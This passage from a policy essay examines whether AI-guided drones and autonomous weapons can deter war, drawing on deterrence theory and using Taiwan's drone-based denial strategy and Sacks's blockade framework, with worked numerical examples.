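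In the first section's example, an attacker expected a net gain of 60 before counting retaliation. Suppose that a nuclear response would do it harm worth 10,000, but that the attacker thinks the chance of one is only 0.5 per cent. Its expected loss from retaliation is 50, so it attacks. Now suppose that the defender also has a swarm that can do harm worth only 100, and that the attacker thinks the defender is 70 per cent likely to send it. That adds 70 to the expected loss, so the attacker no longer expects to gain. The swarm is a hundred times less destructive than the nuclear response, but it deters because the attacker thinks the defender would probably use it.

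This advantage disappears if the attacker thinks its defences can stop enough of the drones. Suppose the defender has only the swarm, and the attacker expects its own defences to halve the harm, from 100 to 50. The attack is then worthwhile even if retaliation is certain. Kallenborn's list of defences against drones includes machine guns, lasers, microwaves that burn out electronics, jamming, false data and simple nets. One count found 537 counter-drone systems on the market. A deep shelter might protect a few people from a nuclear explosion if they had enough warning to reach it.

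It is less clear whether the defences work. Kallenborn cites a model in which four Harpy drones and four off-the-shelf drones attack an American destroyer, and about four of the eight would probably hit it. Jamming could reduce the number of hits considerably, but he also cites the US National Academies, which observed that small drones increasingly fly without a radio link and are therefore harder to jam. The balance between drones and defences may have shifted several times since 2020. This is itself a problem for deterrence, because an attacker who is unsure how many drones would get through may gamble on a good result.

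Hartung expects AI weapons to disappoint their backers as earlier "miracle weapons" did, such as the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam and President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. He says such technologies fell short because they did not work as advertised, because enemies found cheap countermeasures, or because morale and local knowledge decided the war. If he means that AI weapons will not matter in battle, he goes too far, since they already do in Ukraine. But a weapon can matter in battle without deterring anyone from starting a war.

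**Survival.** AI weapons do better at surviving a first strike. Drones are small enough to scatter, and Kallenborn suggests that a state could store them around a city and bring them together only for an attack, leaving the enemy no single base to destroy. An autonomous swarm could also keep fighting after its operators were killed. However, he notes that an enemy might introduce errors into the software through a cyberattack. If every drone runs the same program, one hidden flaw could disable the whole stock, even if the drones are scattered. The swarms of small drones he describes also have limited range, so they could not retaliate across an ocean unless ships or aircraft carried them close to their targets.

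AI may even weaken the existing nuclear deterrent, a risk Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Some theorists think advanced AI could locate and destroy all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. Even the fear of such an attack would weaken crisis stability.

An adversary can see nuclear tests and missile silos but not a swarm's software. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes this as one of the most obvious limits to the nuclear comparison, because people often wrongly assume that great powers can see how far and how fast their rivals have advanced. A state that wants its AI weapons to deter must make them known without showing the enemy how to beat them.

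Punishment also requires the victim to know who attacked. Satellites can usually detect where a ballistic missile took off, but a drone may take off from a field near its target, and many countries may own the same model. Kallenborn thinks that states would struggle to hide their part in a swarm attack, because a swarm is conspicuous and the defender would probably capture some of the drones. That seems right for a large swarm in an open war, but less so for a few drones that strike a power station in peacetime.

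The damage from a drone attack can be hard to establish, whereas the destruction of Nagasaki was not in dispute. In January 2018 Syrian rebels sent ten crude drones against a Russian base in Syria. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Kallenborn notes that Russia claimed to have defeated the drones, while a Syrian opposition group claimed they had destroyed an air-defence launcher worth $400 million. He found little evidence for either claim, and both sides had reasons to lie.

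Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built some of the first drone swarms, according to Kallenborn, who also cites a count of 95 countries with military drones. The low cost of drones attracts small states, which could threaten a powerful neighbour without a nuclear programme, but it also lets many more states threaten one another. Trinkunas and Lin observe that classic ideas of strategic stability assumed two rivals who deterred each other. With dozens of armed states, a government may have to deter several neighbours at once, and the drones it buys against one of them will worry the rest.

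Software that recognises targets well may remain expensive, and a country may have to buy it from abroad. Carneiro, in *The Algorithmic Deterrent*, asks what Palantir's argument means for the sovereignty of states without "algorithmic independence". If a foreign supplier could withhold updates in a crisis, an adversary might doubt that the weapons would work.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so any use would cross a line that everybody recognises. AI weapons have no such line, and a soldier in Ukraine who meets one more AI-guided drone will not see it as the start of a new kind of war. Regular use does make the threat easier to believe, because the enemy has seen that the weapons work and that governments will fire them. But artillery deters in the same way, and armies have fought wars with it for centuries. Nuclear weapons are different because their use is very rare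 and would almost certainly be catastrophic, and neither is true of AI weapons.

### Whether large swarms are weapons of mass destruction

The gap between AI and nuclear weapons might narrow if swarms became large enough. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them with explosive charges. In the film, the manufacturer claims that $25 million worth of drones could wipe out half a city. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who created the film, said that autonomous weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction because a user can launch as many as he wants. *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2023) also says that autonomous weapons have the potential of weapons of mass destruction. *Drone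 Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) treats the question as a matter for the law of war.

Kallenborn thinks, more narrowly, that the only AI weapons that count as weapons of mass destruction are armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves. Such a swarm can grow past any threshold for mass killing, and he argues that it cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020) relies on a definition that the United Nations adopted in 1946, which covers nuclear, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. In his longer study, Kallenborn had argued that this definition would be useless if taken literally, because chemical and biological weapons include poisons that assassins have used to kill one person, and almost any weapon has effects comparable to that.

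Kallenborn suggests a rough minimum of 1,000 drones that each carry as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade, though he admits that the figure is arbitrary. An M67 holds about 180 grams of explosive, so the whole swarm would carry about 180 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb released more than 100,000 times as much energy. Drones waste far less energy, because each one flies to its victim. If 100,000 of these drones each had an even chance of killing one person, they would kill about 50,000, which is close to the top of Kallenborn's range for Nagasaki. But tens of thousands of drones would have to survive the defences and find a target, whereas a single aircraft dropped the Nagasaki bomb.

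In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (Center for a New American Security, 2017), Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons, called the film *Slaughterbots* effective propaganda but a poor argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list of the film's assumptions: governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, there will be no effective defence against them, governments will fail to keep military weapons from terrorists, and terrorists will be capable of large coordinated attacks. Scharre considered these assumptions questionable at best, though he accepted that the basic technology already existed.

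Two of his objections concern terrorists and have little bearing on deterrence between states, but his point about defences is relevant. Kallenborn partly agrees, and remarks that states might hang nets everywhere if such drones became common. The large American shipments of counter-drone systems to the Middle East suggest that militaries respond to the threat. Civilians in an undefended town would have much less protection. Kallenborn expects massed civilians and scattered infantry to be the easiest targets.

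Even if drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, that gives little support to Karp and Zamiska's argument. Chemical and biological weapons also count as weapons of mass destruction, yet Kallenborn thinks that only nuclear weapons are particularly effective as a strategic deterrent. Chemical and biological agents depend on wind, temperature and humidity, and the symptoms of a biological attack may take days to appear. A swarm would be quicker and somewhat less dependent on the weather, but still far easier to stop than a nuclear missile. Kallenborn wants the United States to limit the spread of such swarms and establish norms against their use, and he does not want governments to stockpile them for the sake of peace.

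### Deterrence in kind

Poison gas is the usual precedent for deterring a weapon with the same weapon. Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks of it in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's soldiers, partly because each expected the other to retaliate with gas. The war still killed tens of millions of people.

Gas is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but they may not know whether a pilot or a computer chose them as a target. An enemy who can cheat unnoticed has less reason to fear retaliation. Holding back also means giving up more, because jamming pushes both sides to hand more of the attack to software. Ukraine and Russia both use AI-guided drones, even though each can retaliate in kind.

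The threat of a military response might deter more effectively against very large swarms that attack civilians, since nobody could mistake such an attack for ordinary fighting. Governments would not need their own swarms to make this threat, because a victim could retaliate with missiles or aircraft, and other countries might intervene. Kallenborn wants governments to debate whether some uses of swarms would justify military intervention. He thinks that an attack on civilians with 10,000 drones might, and that an attack on a military base with two drones in an existing war probably would not. He doubts that anyone can set an exact threshold between the two.

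He also argues that it matters which weapons the public regards as uniquely terrible. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria's civil war, but 63 per cent favoured it if the government used chemical weapons against its people. Leaders have been less consistent. President Obama warned that chemical attacks would change his view of intervention but did not strike, while President Trump did, in 2017 and 2018. If governments came to see large swarms in the same way, a ruler who thought of using one would have more reason to fear intervention, though he could not be sure of it. The main deterrents to using AI weapons would then be ordinary military power and a shared sense of what is unacceptable.

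### Whether rivals will build them anyway

Karp and Zamiska's best-supported claim is that rivals will build AI weapons regardless of what the United States does. Kallenborn wrote in 2020 that Russia, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom were all developing drone swarms, and armies now field AI-guided drones in large numbers.

Even so, great powers have given up some weapons. Kallenborn calls the system of treaties and controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons one of the most successful arms control efforts ever, despite its failings. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the conventions against chemical and biological weapons. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the treaty against landmines, which are cheap and useful in ordinary fighting. Small autonomous drones are also cheap and useful, while swarms designed to massacre civilians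 look more like chemical weapons. Rivals may therefore accept limits on the swarms even if they refuse to give up the drones.

Whether a state without AI weapons invites attack depends on what else it has. A country with nuclear submarines and a strong air force would remain very dangerous to attack even without autonomous drones. A small country without nuclear weapons, next to a large neighbour with thousands of drones, has much more reason to worry. It would have to rely mainly on deterrence by denial, and the case for that depends little on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

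Expecting rivals to build AI weapons is also in tension with hoping to keep exclusive control of the best ones. The two are compatible if rivals build only inferior versions, but proponents then have to explain how the lead would last. An article in The Nation (2026) describes Karp's aim as a permanent technological advantage over China. Hartung points out that Americans once hoped for a permanent lead in nuclear weapons as well, and that nine countries now have them. China has ample money and talent for AI. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with that project's level of security, the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

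In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the two superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. If they are right, an American bid for exclusive control of AI weapons would give China a further reason to build its own, and a Chinese strategist could defend that decision with Palantir's argument that the other side will not pause.

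## Deterring an attack by making it likely to fail

Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and lies 170 kilometres across the sea from China, a much stronger neighbour that claims it. Taiwan cannot threaten China with ruin, but it might be able to make an invasion fail. Large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons could threaten so much of a landing fleet that the Chinese government would expect to lose and would not invade. This is deterrence by denial, and the argument for it does not depend on comparing autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons.

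A threat to defeat an invasion is also easier to believe than a nuclear threat, because a government whose beaches are under attack has every reason to shoot at the landing craft. The attacker only has to judge whether the weapons work and whether there are enough of them.

An invasion fleet is a good target for defenders. *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a Center for a New American Security study (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026), cites an estimate that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. China's ships would have to cross the strait many times, so sinking a ship early would also prevent it from carrying troops on later trips.

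### Hellscape

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones would hold up the fleet and buy time for other forces to arrive. (The word may be older: Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, a note for the US Naval War College, traces it to Paparo's command in August 2023.)

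Pettyjohn and Campbell think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. Unless American troops were already on the island, their drones would have to come from further away, so they would cost more and be fewer. The plan extends the "porcupine" strategy that American analysts have urged on Taiwan since 2008. That strategy favours many small, mobile weapons over a few large ones that China could easily find and destroy.

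The study divides the approach to Taiwan into four zones. Between 80 and 40 kilometres from the coast, long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones and a smaller number of cruise missiles would strike the fleet. From 40 to 5 kilometres, sea mines would slow the landing craft while more drones attacked them. The craft would need about ten minutes to cross the last 5 kilometres, where soldiers on the shore could see them and fly small drones into them. The fourth zone is the beach, where ships must stop to unload.

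Most of the drones would be too small to sink a warship. But a ship that loses its radar or communications may have to withdraw for repairs, and a few days' absence could ruin the timetable of a landing.

### Why autonomy matters under jamming

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to jam satellite navigation and the radio links that drone pilots use. In the outer zone, drones would therefore have to find the fleet on their own and attack whatever ship their sensors detected, which would make them autonomous weapons. Many drones in Ukraine home in on targets with cameras, but Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that cameras would work at sea and recommend small radars instead. Near the shore, where operators can pick out the ships themselves, the drones would need only last-mile guidance to cope with jamming, so they would be AI-enabled but not autonomous.

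An example with invented numbers shows how much jamming could matter. Suppose Taiwan launches 1,000 drones and it takes four hits to disable a ship. If 40 per cent of the drones hit, they score 400 hits and disable at most 100 ships. If jamming cuts the hit rate to 10 per cent, they score 100 hits and disable at most 25. These are upper limits because some ships will take more than four hits and others will take too few to be disabled.

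Taiwan could make up the difference by launching 4,000 drones, or it could improve the software. Suppose the hit rate falls because jamming cuts the link to 750 of every 1,000 drones. The 250 that keep their link still score 100 hits. If the other 750 can guide themselves half as well as a pilot could, 20 per cent of them hit, which adds 150. The total of 250 hits is enough for 62 ships. Without the software, Taiwan would have to launch another 1,500 drones to score as many hits.

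The real hit rate may be closer to the lower figure. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate what 100 long-range drones like the Iranian Shahed would achieve by multiplying four probabilities. They assume that half of the drones work, half of those get through and hit something, half of the hits fall on a ship no other drone has hit, and one in five of these disables the ship. This gives 2.5 disabled ships per 100 drones, or 25 per 1,000. They expect 50 cruise missiles in the same raid to disable nearly eight ships. China has more than 140 major warships, so they recommend repeated waves.

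Over repeated crossings, the hit rate matters even more. A fleet that lands 19,000 troops per trip would land 190,000 in ten trips if it lost no ships. If drones disabled a tenth of the remaining ships on each trip before their troops got ashore, it would land about 111,000. If they disabled 40 per cent each time, it would land about 28,000, nearly all of them in the first five trips. This assumes that Taiwan has enough drones for every crossing and that China cannot replace its ships. China does plan to use civilian vessels, but they would be easy targets until its troops controlled the area around the beach.

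### Replicator

The United States has already tried to build up large numbers of cheap drones quickly in peacetime. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own," said Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, referring to China's People's Liberation Army (The Washington Times, 2025).

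Nobody outside the government can say whether Replicator reached its target. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and her former speechwriter (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. They quote a former official who said the programme had delivered "hundreds" of systems by June 2025 and had thousands more on contract, but they do not know whether the rest arrived on time. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress that year that the programme had made "enormous strides".

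The Wall Street Journal, however, found that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, according to Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of an institute that favours military restraint. Some existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different types of drones in an attack. Without it, a military with thousands of drones may be able to send only a few at a time, which a fleet's defences are well equipped to handle.

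The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon then asked for about $54 billion, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon's research chief told a defence forum that the group concentrates on larger one-way attack drones for the Pacific, while a separate programme buys small ones (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon is therefore still pursuing the idea behind Replicator, but it must turn the requested money into working weapons before they could stop a landing.

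### Taiwan's own drones

Taiwan can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and wants to make 180,000 a year by 2028, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. Ukraine makes about 200,000 a month, or as many in a day or two as Taiwan can now make in a year.

Taiwan has been slow to fund its drones. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the cabinet proposed spending NT$210 billion ($6.6 billion) over six years on domestically made drones, which opposition parties had cut from an earlier defence bill. In August the opposition-controlled parliament authorised up to NT$240 billion, but capped spending at NT$40 billion a year and required the government to get the money approved in each annual budget, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Taiwan’s Parliament Finally Passes Drone Bill to Back Hedgehog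 Strategy* (2026). Spending cannot begin until the 2027 budget passes, and the 2026 budget did not pass until August 2026.

Under the cabinet's plan, Taiwan would have bought roughly 210,000 drones and uncrewed vessels by 2031. That averages 35,000 a year, about a fifth of the production target, so manufacturers would need foreign customers or much larger orders at home to meet it. The plan also implies an average price of about $31,000. At that price, the 4,000 drones in the jamming example would cost about as much as one of the F-16V fighters that Taiwan moved to buy in 2019, at $8.1 billion for 66. Long-range drones would cost more than the average, but the comparison shows why supporters want Taiwan to buy fewer jets.

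According to the study, a large arsenal is also of little use without a plan and trained crews. Taiwan's military has expanded its drone training, but mostly in basic operation, and it still sees drones mainly as a way to observe the enemy and strike soldiers and vehicles at short range.

### Objections and replies

Drones are effective in large numbers, so a defender who runs out loses the advantage. Focus Taiwan's *Special budget needed to boost munitions, drone production* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese general said in April that the island's munitions fell short of the 120-day reserve the defence ministry wants. The ministry wants to produce more at home, because China would probably cut the sea routes. The attacker's stocks run down as well. Each warship carries a limited number of interceptor missiles, and Pettyjohn and Campbell propose sending decoys with the drones to make the fleet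 waste them. A landing also has to succeed fairly quickly, so the drones that Taiwan holds on the first day matter far more than those it could build in the third month.

**China may attack without invading.** A blockade would be harder to defeat with short-range drones than an invasion, and the study accepts that Taiwan could not stop most of China's ballistic missiles. It argues that only an invasion would assure China of control. That fairly addresses the fear of conquest, but Taiwan could still suffer a great deal in a blockade without an invasion.

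**Countermeasures improve.** According to Easton, Chinese defence experts have proposed developing lasers for ships, improving electronic warfare and striking American supply lines. Lasers do not use up missiles, so they would weaken the plan to exhaust the fleet's defences. Chinese militia boats could also carry reflectors and false heat sources, which may easily fool a drone that attacks any ship it detects. Supporters reply that the fleet would face mines, drones and missiles together, and that defences suited to one may not suit another. This is a persuasive case for using the weapons together, but it implies that cheap drones cannot stop an attack alone. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) cites an earlier finding that drones had changed existing ways of fighting without revolutionising them.

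**Production lags.** Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, August 2026) argues that a major war might begin too soon for the United States to adapt. Mass-producing autonomous drones would require far more manufacturing and substitutes for Chinese components that do not yet exist. Armies would also have to rewrite their doctrine and training. Steckler, a former army aviator who interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and American officials, adds that drones still need significant involvement from pilots. Taiwan is trying to build a supply chain without Chinese parts, and in December 2025 its drone industry signed an agreement with Poland's to work on one. Until such a chain exists, China could cut off the parts before it attacked. Production is the hardest of these objections to answer, because an enemy has no reason to be deterred by drones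 that may not arrive for years.

**China may want Taiwan too much to be deterred this way.** In the first section's example, the prize was worth 100 and the losses from fighting were 20, so an attack stopped being worthwhile once the chance of success fell below 20 per cent. If the prize is worth 400 and the losses stay the same, the chance has to fall below 5 per cent. China's leaders regard Taiwan as part of their country, so they may be willing to attack even with a low chance of success. But their losses from a failed invasion would probably be far greater than 20, which would raise the threshold.

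It is unclear how China's leaders see these odds. Chinese officials have answered Hellscape with insults, and the defence ministry's spokesman said its American advocates should prepare to burn in hell. But Easton finds that many Chinese military experts take the plan seriously, though some of them also regard it as a ploy to weaken China's resolve. He concludes that the Communist Party's leaders find the ideas disquieting but probably do not believe the efforts have succeeded. If he is right, the drones may help deter an attack in future, but they explain little of the present peace.

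### Jervis's four cases

China can build the same weapons in larger numbers. FlightGlobal reports that neither Taiwan nor the United States can match China's commercial drone industry. The PLA could launch swarms from land, ships or aircraft against vessels in the strait, according to *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), published by the American research organisation CNA.

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that such weapons can make both sides safer or less safe, depending on whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Together, these two factors give four cases.

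| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Every purchase alarms the neighbours, and attacking first may pay. Jervis called this case "doubly dangerous" | Purchases still alarm the neighbours, but a state can protect itself without buying enough to threaten them |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Attacks may succeed, but a state that plans one gives itself away by what it buys | The safest case: peaceful states buy defensive weapons, and nobody gains much by attacking |

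Sacks links deterrence by denial to the cases where defenders have the advantage. But he fears that secrecy is pushing autonomous weapons into the doubly dangerous case, because rivals cannot tell what the weapons are for and each side wants to move first. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) raise a similar worry about nuclear forces in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, arguing that technologies that seem designed for a disarming first strike speed up an arms race instead of strengthening deterrence.

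The Taiwan Strait favours defenders, because an invader has to cross open water while they fire from hiding places in cities and forests. Whether China can tell that Taiwan's drones are defensive depends largely on their range. A small drone that flies 5 kilometres, or a sea mine, cannot threaten the Chinese mainland from Taiwan. But Pettyjohn and Campbell also want attack drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres and drone boats that can travel 750 kilometres, so that crews can launch them from safer positions all over the island. That range also makes the weapons look more offensive, because they could reach Chinese ports before a fleet sailed, which might give each side a reason to strike first.

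Range is easier to judge than autonomy, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one but cannot enlarge its battery or fuel tank. A government that wants to deter an invasion without alarming its neighbour could therefore buy mostly short-range drones and mines, though it would lose the chance to destroy some of the invading ships far from shore.

Even short-range drones defend whoever holds the coast. Sacks applies his framework to a case where China seizes territory quickly and then tries to deter the United States from taking it back. If Chinese troops had already captured Taiwan, they could station their own drones along the same beaches, and American ships would have to cross open water.

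## Making a threat visible and believable

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders plan to announce the machine in a few days, but before they do, an American general who has never heard of it sends his bombers to attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) treats the film as one of the most insightful works on deterrence. Taiwan's drones could similarly fail to deter China if its leaders didn't know what the drones can do, or doubted that anyone would dare to switch them on.

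Tests can show that a weapon works, but doubts about whether its owner would risk a war by using it need a different remedy.

### What a rival can see

A rival can count drones on their launchers, but it cannot see whether their software can recognise a destroyer in fog or cope with jamming. The owner could convince the rival by explaining how the drones find their targets, but the most persuasive details are often the ones the rival needs to choose the right decoys, such as radar reflectors.

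In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long study this problem for all military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Rivals will not take a capability into account if it is hidden, but they may find ways to counter it if it is revealed. Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal their secrets, but Green and Long think this needs qualifying for long rivalries in peacetime. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated, and if the rival might not manage to counter it.

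Stealth aircraft met the second condition. Knowing that the aircraft existed did not enable Soviet commanders to detect them on radar. The US Air Force flew the F-117 in secret for years before acknowledging it in 1988. An article in War on the Rocks describes the unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2 bomber as an American success against the Soviet Union. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can provoke a rival into spending money on defences against something it only half understands.

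AI weapons don't meet these conditions as well. If an enemy learns to fool one version of the software, the owner may be able to install another, provided its engineers have a different method ready. This makes revealing the software less risky than revealing an aircraft that took ten years to build. But countermeasures may also be cheap, since a reflector costs far less than a new radar network.

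A government could try to show what its AI weapons can do while hiding how they work. For instance, it could publish film of a swarm sinking an old ship without saying how the drones found it. Rivals may not believe the film. Nobody has verified the Chinese broadcast of one soldier controlling 200 drones, for example.

### Sacks's blockade

Sacks fears that secrecy makes rivals suspect the worst of each other's autonomous weapons. He has a framework for such cases. He imagines a state that has closed off a stretch of sea with autonomous weapons. Its operators have left them permanently in autonomous mode, and the weapons will attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. The state has tried to make this known, and an aggressor's crewed ships are approaching.

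The outcome depends on whether the weapons will reliably do what their owner intends, which Sacks calls predictable lethality, and on whether the owner has convinced the aggressor that they will. These two conditions give four cases.

| Sacks's name for the case | Do the weapons work as intended? | Has the owner convinced the aggressor? | What the aggressor faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire deterrence | Yes | Yes | A known line and a known response |
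| Tripwire bluff | No, or the tests gave mixed results | Yes | A line that looks real until somebody learns the truth |
| Single-side uncertainty | Yes | No | A guess about weapons that do in fact work |
| Brinkmanship deterrence | No | No | A line whose effect neither side can predict |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable case because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if a ship crosses it, and no angry or frightened officer has to decide at the last moment. A tripwire bluff lasts only until the aggressor begins to doubt the weapons, because it then has a reason to call the bluff.

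He describes the other two cases partly as stages in a weapon's development. When the software has learned from too little data, both sides are uncertain. With more and better data the weapons become reliable, but if the owner tests them in secret, only the owner knows this. Once the rival can observe the tests, the two sides can move to tripwire deterrence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the aggressor values breaking the blockade at 100 and would lose 200 if the weapons attacked its ships. It should turn back if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in three. If the real chance is 90 per cent and the aggressor knows it, it expects to lose 170 by sailing on, so it stops. If it believes the chance is only 20 per cent, it expects to gain 40, so it sails on and is very likely to be attacked. A weapon good enough to deter can therefore fail to prevent a battle because the aggressor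 underestimates the chance that it will fire. A successful bluff can prevent a battle even if the weapons would fire only 20 per cent of the time.

These weapons are already in use, since their operators have activated them. A state that kept the same weapons in port would also have to convince the aggressor that somebody would switch them on in time.

Sacks's framework covers restraint in less detail. A fleet has a reason to stop at the line only if it will be safe when it stops. If the software misjudges distances or mistakes a ferry for a warship, ships may come under attack whether they cross or not, and the threat loses much of its force. Engineers cannot easily rule out such mistakes, because these weapons use neural networks, which Sacks calls black boxes, and nobody can trace their decisions step by step. As an early example of unpredictable software, he cites chatbots in China that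 criticised the Communist Party in 2017 before officials took them offline.

An aggressor could also probe the blockade by sending an uncrewed boat over the line. If the weapons attack, the aggressor loses a cheap boat and learns how they behave. If they don't, the aggressor learns that the threat was a bluff without risking a sailor. Sacks's aggressor sends crewed ships, so his scenario doesn't cover this.

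### Testing in the open

Sacks advises the United States to test and evaluate its autonomous weapons more openly, so that rivals can judge the weapons for themselves. He suggests revealing a new weapon in a large exercise, which would show China that American commanders had another option and would probably make it suspect that they were hiding something better. He acknowledges that rivals would also learn from the tests and might speed up their own programmes.

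Open tests could go a long way towards showing that a weapon works. If a rival watches 20 tests and the weapon hits the intruder every time, the rival can be fairly confident that it works at least 86 per cent of the time, because a weapon that failed 14 per cent of the time would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of such a run. That success rate is far higher than the one-in-three chance that turned the fleet back in the example.

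Showing that the weapons will hold fire when they should takes much more testing. If 300 ships pass at a safe distance and the weapons ignore them all, the same reasoning rules out only error rates above about 1 per cent. On a route used by 1,000 ships a month, a 1 per cent error rate would mean ten attacks a month on ships that had stayed away from the line.

Both calculations assume that war will resemble the tests. Sacks himself warns that real combat often involves situations that were not in the software's training. He also expects states to use more military deception in peacetime, so that their rivals train weapons on false data. A navy that knows its rival is photographing its ships can change how the ships look or move. The rival would then test its weapons against an outdated version of the fleet, and both sides might misjudge how well the weapons work.

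An outside observer of a drone test cannot tell whether a pilot is steering the drone, and the owner can change its software afterward. Inspectors who watched a nuclear test could at least assume that the same design would explode again.

The advice also works only if both sides want clarity. In 2013 China's Academy of Military Science, the army's main research institute, argued in a report that unpredictability strengthens deterrence. Sacks adds that Chinese scholars have written about using limited force to deter an opponent by showing what China can do. A live strike of that sort would be a more convincing test than any exercise, but it might cause inadvertent escalation if the other side took it for the start of a war.

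Sacks's advice therefore seems sound for weapons that guard a fixed line and that an enemy cannot easily fool. But if a weapon relies on a secret method of recognizing targets, an open test could reveal that method.

### Costly signals

A rival may believe that a weapon works but still think its owner is bluffing. Any government gains if others give in to its threats, so even one that would never fight has a reason to make them. A verbal threat alone therefore does not show whether a government would carry it out.

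Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their words more convincing. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilisation. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking.

Suppose two governments threaten the same neighbour over a piece of land. One values the land at 200 and the other at 50. Each would have an even chance of winning a war, which would cost it 60 whether it won or lost. The keener government expects a net gain of 40 from fighting, so its threat is real. The other expects a net loss of 35, so it is bluffing. If threats are free, both governments make them and the neighbour can't tell them apart. If mobilising troops costs 55, only the keener government will do it, because the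 bluffer would spend 55 to get land it values at 50. The neighbour can then believe whichever government mobilises.

A public promise, by contrast, can turn a bluff into a real threat. Suppose the bluffing government promises its voters that it will never back down, and it would lose 40 in support if it broke the promise. If the neighbour refuses to give way, the government will now choose to fight, because fighting would lose it only 35.

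Uncrewed weapons seem to make poor signals because they are cheap. If moving drones to the border costs only 5, the bluffer will pay that for a chance of land worth 50, so the neighbour learns almost nothing from seeing them there. Soldiers are more convincing. Zegart, in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, recalls that the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany during the Cold War as a tripwire. They were too few to win a ground war against the Soviet Union, but an invasion would have killed many of them and so drawn the United States into the war. The strategist Glenn Snyder compared such troops to a plate-glass window that an aggressor has to smash. Americans would probably care much less about losing drones.

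This matters more when a country promises to defend an ally than when it promises to defend itself. American drones on Taiwan's beaches would do less than American soldiers to convince China that the United States would fight for the island.

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that the effect of cheap weapons depends on who the opponent is. Autonomous weapons can make the whole war cheaper for a strong state that faces a weak one, since its own people are in little danger. Suppose the cost of war in the example falls from 60 to 10. The government that values the land at 50 now expects to gain 15 by fighting, so it is no longer bluffing. It doesn't need an expensive signal, because the neighbour can see that carrying out the threat would be easy. (The same fall in cost may also make wars more likely.)

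If the opponent can do serious damage in return, the war still costs 60, even if the first drones are cheap to send. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong states that confront each other to keep using troops in harm's way and expensive preparations as signals. They also warn that states that come to rely on drones may start to see traditional signals, such as tripwire forces, as too expensive for a limited dispute. Leaders would then stake their reputations more often, which makes it harder to back down and in some cases makes conflict more likely.

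A signal does not always have to be expensive to be credible. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested four kinds of cost in experiments and found that each could improve credibility when it was high. Reducible costs, which shrink if the sender carries out the threat, improved credibility even when they were low. A state's spending on drones may work partly like this, because the state gets some of the value back if it has to fight.

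### Whether owning drones can coerce

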